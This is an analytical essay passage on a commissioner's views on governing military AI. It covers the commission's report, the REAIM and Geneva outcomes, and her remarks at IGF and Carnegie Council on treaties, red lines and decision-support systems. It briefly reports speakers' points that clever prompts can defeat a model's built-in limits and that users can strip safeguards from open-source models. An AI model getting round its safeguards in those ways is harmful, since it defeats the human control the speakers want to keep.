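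Viveros's criticism of soft law still applies to most of the report. A government that ignores the recommendations on testing breaks no new obligation and answers to nobody abroad. The armies most likely to follow them are those that already take the law seriously. The commissioners also qualify many requests with phrases such as "as appropriate" or "if states wish". Governments tend to weaken what experts propose, so an independent commission that starts with a compromise can expect them to agree to even less than it proposed.

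The commissioners could have combined the two approaches by keeping the national measures, which are useful, and recommending an international body to check them later. Their footnote comes close to this. If they had moved it into the recommendations, they would have lost some support, but governments would have known what the national measures were supposed to lead to.

### What governments did next

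The commission published the report on 24 September 2025. At a GC REAIM side event at the UN on 16 October, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, welcomed the call for a binding instrument on nuclear weapons. She urged states to pursue it in the General Assembly and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process. Horowitz said all states should be able to support the practical recommendations.

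Nakamitsu, a senior official who followed the subject closely, also credited the commission with recommending a red line against AI that selects and engages targets autonomously. The commissioners had only quoted that line from the UN advisory body. The misreading may help advocates of a ban, but a government that opposes one can correctly point out that the commission never proposed it.

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, in which participants "take note of" the commission's report. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a text without endorsing it. The participants do adopt a "responsible by design" approach, and they call for testing, training, legal reviews, audit trails and incident reporting. They also invite industry to address "design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces proactively", which closely resembles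 the commission's guidance for companies.

*Pathways to Action* did not adopt the commission's more demanding proposals. It does not mention nuclear weapons or a framework convention. It offers voluntary confidence-building measures, including arrangements for communicating in a crisis, instead of a binding incidents agreement. It refers to future REAIM hosts but does not create a permanent dialogue, and it suggests regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs instead of the one central network the commission wanted. This supports the worry that governments would weaken an already cautious report. The document doesn't list the states that endorsed it, so it doesn't show whether the major military powers accepted even these terms.

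Governments discussed binding rules for autonomous weapons separately, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Mexico and six other countries had proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

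On 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the instrument's content and legal status remain open. It may therefore not become binding. Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

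The Geneva decision only partly supports the commission's caution. A bolder report would probably not have persuaded Russia or the United States, but around 100 governments already wanted binding rules. Those governments could write a treaty without the objectors, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either of the earlier two.

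## What she has said at REAIM meetings and as a commissioner elsewhere

Viveros spoke publicly about AI and security while the commission was drafting its report and after it had finished. Transcripts cover at least four occasions: two sessions of the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, and an interview and a panel in 2025 at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. No transcript of her remarks at a REAIM summit or a commission meeting appears to be public.

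### Seoul and A Coruña

Commissioners and experts attended many of the sessions at the Seoul summit in September 2024, according to HCSS (2024). This record of attendance does not show what any of them argued.

The programme for the A Coruña summit, dated three days before the opening, lists Viveros in two sessions on 4 February (REAIM, 2026). The first was a morning roundtable on autonomous weapon systems, and the second was an evening session on the commission's report as a "connector" between separate governance efforts. The other evening speakers were Garcia, van den Hoven, Chengeta and Horowitz, who with Viveros made up the commission's whole drafting committee, so the organisers evidently wanted the drafters to explain the text. The programme lists only the expected speakers and does not record what she said.

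### A treaty by 2026

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, took place in Riyadh in December 2024. The first session with Viveros, on 16 December, was about regulating autonomous weapons. Its announcement, IGF's *An Oppenheimer Moment* (2024), likened the issue to the atomic bomb, whose development Robert Oppenheimer led.

The two transcripts are the organisers' captions in IGF's *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weopon Systems* (2024) and a cleaner version in Digital Watch's *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). Both contain errors, so her wording is most reliable where they agree. Digital Watch's machine-made summaries help in finding a passage but are unsafe to quote. The summary of this session wrongly attributes to Viveros a call by Austria's ambassador, Gregor Schusterschitz, to move from discussions to negotiations.

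When the moderator asked her to respond to the earlier speakers and explain the commission's work, Viveros said she was leading its workstream on peace and security. The claim in her ICRAC profile therefore dates back to at least December 2024. The commissioners had met in Stellenbosch a month earlier to consolidate their workstreams' work, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*. Ernst Noorman, an ambassador of the Dutch government, which created the commission, sat on the same panel and did not correct her, though he may not have known who led each workstream. This is still her own account, but it is more credible than a line in a biography because she gave it in public while the workstreams were active.

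She also said she had led the UN advisory body's consultations on peace and security, and that its members had disagreed over whether to cover military uses at all. They eventually did, "but it was a struggle", she said.

She complained that developers and operators can't work out what to do from words used in existing governance, such as "responsible", "ethical" and "safe". She wanted guidelines for the development stage, which is close to the commission's later idea of responsibility by design, but didn't want to hinder innovation. Because enforcement would be harder still, she called for a binding treaty by 2026, the deadline that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had proposed. The treaty would ban systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. A central authority would oversee it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

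A weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful, so this version of the prohibition would mostly confirm existing law. It could still be useful if states agreed on which systems fail the test. Kevin Whelan of Amnesty International, who also wanted a treaty by 2026, asked for a wider ban that covered systems people cannot meaningfully control and all systems designed to target people. An automatic gun that reliably recognised enemy soldiers in an area without civilians might pass Viveros's test, but Amnesty would prohibit it.

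Viveros was cautious about the comparison with Oppenheimer. Governments turned nuclear fission into a weapon in secret, she argued, and the fear of mutual destruction then restrained them. AI has had civilian and military uses from the beginning, much of it is open source, and it is cheaper and harder to trace than a uranium plant. These are good reasons to doubt the comparison, but they also count against her own model for an oversight authority. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and visit the few plants that enrich it, but she didn't explain what AI inspectors would look for.

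She was more guarded about drone swarms than in her essay earlier that year, where she claimed that large swarms are already weapons of mass destruction. She now said swarms had the "potential of being a weapon of mass destruction", which is closer to the commission's eventual wording. She may have been speaking loosely, since the essay's claim also depended on a swarm's size.

Three other speakers gave reasons to doubt an early treaty. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, argued that rules need technology that can enforce them, and that nobody yet knows how to contain AI agents. Chris Painter, a former US cyber ambassador, thought two years was too short, given the rivalry between states and the uncertainty about the technology, and expected norms of behaviour to come first. Ram Mohan, of the internet company Identity Digital, wanted more research and simulation before any treaty,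 because clever prompts can defeat the limits that engineers build into a model. He added that human overseers can rely only on intuition if nobody understands how a system reached its conclusion.

Viveros answered some of this in her closing remarks, when audience members asked what to do about companies whose systems were already used in wars. She said that armed forces were testing these systems live in the field, with no phase in between. She also said that technical standards were the only measurable way to verify safeguards, and that without cooperation from industry, governments would be "drafting dead paper". This partly answers Cerf's point, but she didn't address Painter's point about rivalry between states. Painter was right about timing, since two years later governments had agreed only to draw up an instrument by 2028.

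Mohan's argument shows that engineers can't reliably program the law into a model. It is weaker against a treaty than it looks, because a treaty can also restrict where and against what an army uses a weapon, and commanders can follow those limits without understanding the software.

Her remarks went beyond her writing most clearly in their emphasis on the Global South. Viveros argued that countries of the Global North would not use these weapons against one another, and that the Global South would suffer most because it had no capacity to respond. The war in Ukraine is an obvious exception to the first claim. The second is better supported. Olga Cavalli, dean of Argentina's defence university, said that Latin American countries mostly buy such technology, at great expense, and struggle to train people in it. Viveros also suggested extending the OECD's monitoring of civilian AI incidents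 to peace and security, since the lack of data was itself a risk. This gave the incident reporting in her November essay a concrete starting point.

### Law in war and outside it

On 18 December Viveros took part in a workshop on AI in warfare. The other speakers were Mohamed Sheikh-Ali of the ICRC, the Pakistani technology lawyer Anoosha Shaigan, and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who also belonged to the commission's expert advisory group. IGF's *AI in Warfare* (2024) contains the captions, and Digital Watch's *AI in Warfare* (2024) contains a second transcript.

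When the moderator asked about international law and the future of AI in warfare, Viveros replied that she didn't like to confine the subject to warfare, because people also use these technologies to attack civilians in peacetime. Police, border guards, criminal gangs, terrorists and mercenaries all use the same technology, but the law treats them differently. Besides humanitarian law, she named human rights law, the law on the use of force, state responsibility, international criminal law, and national rules on liability and procurement.

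In an armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, while police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Whelan had argued at the earlier session that autonomous weapons in policing would be inherently unlawful, because an officer has to keep reassessing whether force is necessary. He thought a machine complex enough to do that would be too unpredictable for anyone to control.

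Afina's account of UNIDIR's regional consultations suggests that Viveros's broad approach is partly Latin American. Afina said that states in Latin America and the Caribbean gave more attention to human rights law because of their fight against transnational organised crime. African states also gave it more attention, while states elsewhere focused mainly on humanitarian law.

Viveros said that international law was being violated with "complete impunity" in a world where "compliance seems to be optional". She concluded, as in her November essay, that AI needs a binding global framework with means of enforcement. But the laws being violated were already binding. Another treaty would help only if it were better enforced, and governments that ignore the present rules are the least likely to accept inspectors. Viveros conceded that enforcement would be the hardest part and said that people had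 to be ambitious.

Afina started from the assumption that military AI is already arriving. She wanted engineers to turn legal duties into technical requirements before a system leaves the laboratory, and armed forces to apply the law when they buy systems as well. States could still ban some uses later. Her approach can begin without a treaty, but it depends on governments that want to comply. Sheikh-Ali was also interested in early design and described the ICRC's talks with technology companies in Silicon Valley and China. He also called binding treaties necessary. Digital Watch's summary wrongly attributes that statement to Viveros, but this barely misrepresents her position, since she had also asked for a binding framework.

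The others said more about accountability than Viveros did, although it was the subject of her 2021 study. Shaigan added the people who train operators to the usual list of those who might be held responsible. She mentioned proposals for an international tribunal for military AI but asked whether one was needed when international courts already exist. The summary misreports this as a recommendation to set one up. Sheikh-Ali thought that humanitarian law clearly applies to autonomous weapons, but that it is unclear who is responsible when their use violates it.

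Viveros made two further claims that go beyond her essays. She called the distinction between offensive and defensive capabilities "completely illusory", because the same technology serves both. Much software does serve both, but a ship's gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles is still more defensive than a drone that hunts for targets. She also warned against discussing the supposed advantages of military AI, such as greater precision, separately from its known faults. This briefly answered people who defend the technology on humanitarian grounds.

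Viveros's strictest statement came near the end, when the online moderator asked whether explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow, could secure human oversight of targeting. Afina said that opaque systems make it harder to carry out the legally required investigations of possible violations, and that better documentation would help. She added that a commander who follows such a system's recommendation remains responsible to some degree. Sheikh-Ali insisted on human control no matter how advanced the technology became. Viveros agreed with him "entirely" and added that nobody should use a technology, especially when lives are at stake, without completely understanding and controlling all its effects.

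Few weapons would pass that test, and humanitarian law requires only feasible precautions. Two days earlier, she had proposed a much looser standard, under which any system that can comply with humanitarian law would be regulated. She also objected to the usual term "lethal autonomous weapon systems". The captions have "legal" where she presumably said "lethal", but her meaning is clear because she went on to say that the rules should also cover injury and the use of AI to pick out people for detention.

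### Minerals and the arms race

In June 2025, about a week before the commission's last meeting, Viveros gave a podcast interview to Carnegie Council, *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency* (2025). The host, Kevin Maloney, introduced her as a commissioner, but she didn't discuss the commission's work. Most of the conversation was about access to technology in the Global South.

Maloney asked where the Global South fits into the rivalry between the United States and China. Viveros answered by linking AI to armed conflict in a way she had not in Riyadh. She argued that the race for AI needs minerals and that the rush for them feeds wars, so "blood chips" were replacing blood diamonds. On this view, AI can contribute to violence in poorer countries long before anyone uses it in a weapon. She named no mine or conflict, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

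Viveros disagreed when Maloney said that AI companies promise a sunny future. She said they were "promising apocalypse and destruction in order to fuel the arms race" and to get resources for it. Some companies may well benefit from such warnings, but academics with no company to promote also give them, including her fellow commissioner Stuart Russell.

Her remedy in the interview also differed from the one in her essays. To help the Global South, she proposed a platform that would connect researchers and entrepreneurs there without depending on governments. That may spread useful technology, but only governments can negotiate limits on weapons, and she proposed no such limits in the interview.

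### Decision support and the red line

Two months after the commission finished, Viveros joined a panel in New York, Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the cognitive abilities of an educated adult. Maloney this time introduced her as head of IQuilibriumAI and of her HumAIne Foundation, so she was speaking as a former commissioner.

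The moderator, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, asked how people and states could keep their agency once such systems entered international affairs. Viveros objected to the premise, saying that AI is a tool and humans are still in charge of it. She said they should therefore agree on red lines, both in law and as technical safeguards that stay with a system wherever people use it. She wanted the legal red lines to be global, because developers can otherwise move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

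Fournier-Tombs then asked whether more capable AI might make subtler decisions about human beings, and so be less risky. Michael Breen of Anthropic, an AI company, said one could ask whether military AI would save more lives than it takes, or whether a machine should ever decide to kill, whatever the numbers. Viveros took the second approach and called decisions of life and death "a big red line". She applied it to weapons and also to policing, border control, life support and the death penalty.

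This is a firmer position than the one she took in Riyadh. The treaty she wanted in December 2024 would have banned systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, so a machine that could be made to comply would not have been covered. The red line of 2025 would rule out that machine too, because she objects to delegating the decision at all. Her objection also doesn't depend on whether machines make more mistakes than soldiers, the comparison on which Heller bases his defence of autonomous weapons.

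Viveros described the red line as the present consensus, but states had not agreed on it, as she indicated when she said that objections kept blocking the talks in Geneva. She proposed moving the talks to the UN General Assembly, where a few governments can't prevent a decision. A year earlier, Noorman had argued for Geneva because all the large military powers take part there, which makes agreement harder but also more valuable. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons supports his argument, since states negotiated it under a General Assembly mandate and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

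Her hope for technical red lines is harder to defend. She wanted engineers to build a safeguard into any type of system to stop it from crossing the line. Mohan had warned her panel in Riyadh that users can get around such safeguards, and they can remove them from an open-source model, which she had called harder to control. A program that identifies vehicles in photographs also cannot detect whether someone will use its output to plan a road or a strike.

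She was most emphatic about decision support. In her 2024 post she had argued that targeting software could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons. Now she called such programs "the most dangerous systems", because armed forces were already using them and because "cognitive offloading" makes it easy to delegate decisions to them on a large scale. The term is not in her post but is in the commission's report. She may have picked it up from her colleagues on the commission, though researchers use it often enough that she could have found it elsewhere.

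Viveros hoped states would conclude a treaty on fully autonomous weapons in 2026. She called decision support "a whole different conversation", and her only specific request was for more discussion of it. Her general rule, that states should heavily regulate whatever they don't prohibit, would cover targeting software in principle. But she didn't say what the regulations should require, or how an inspector could tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved one.
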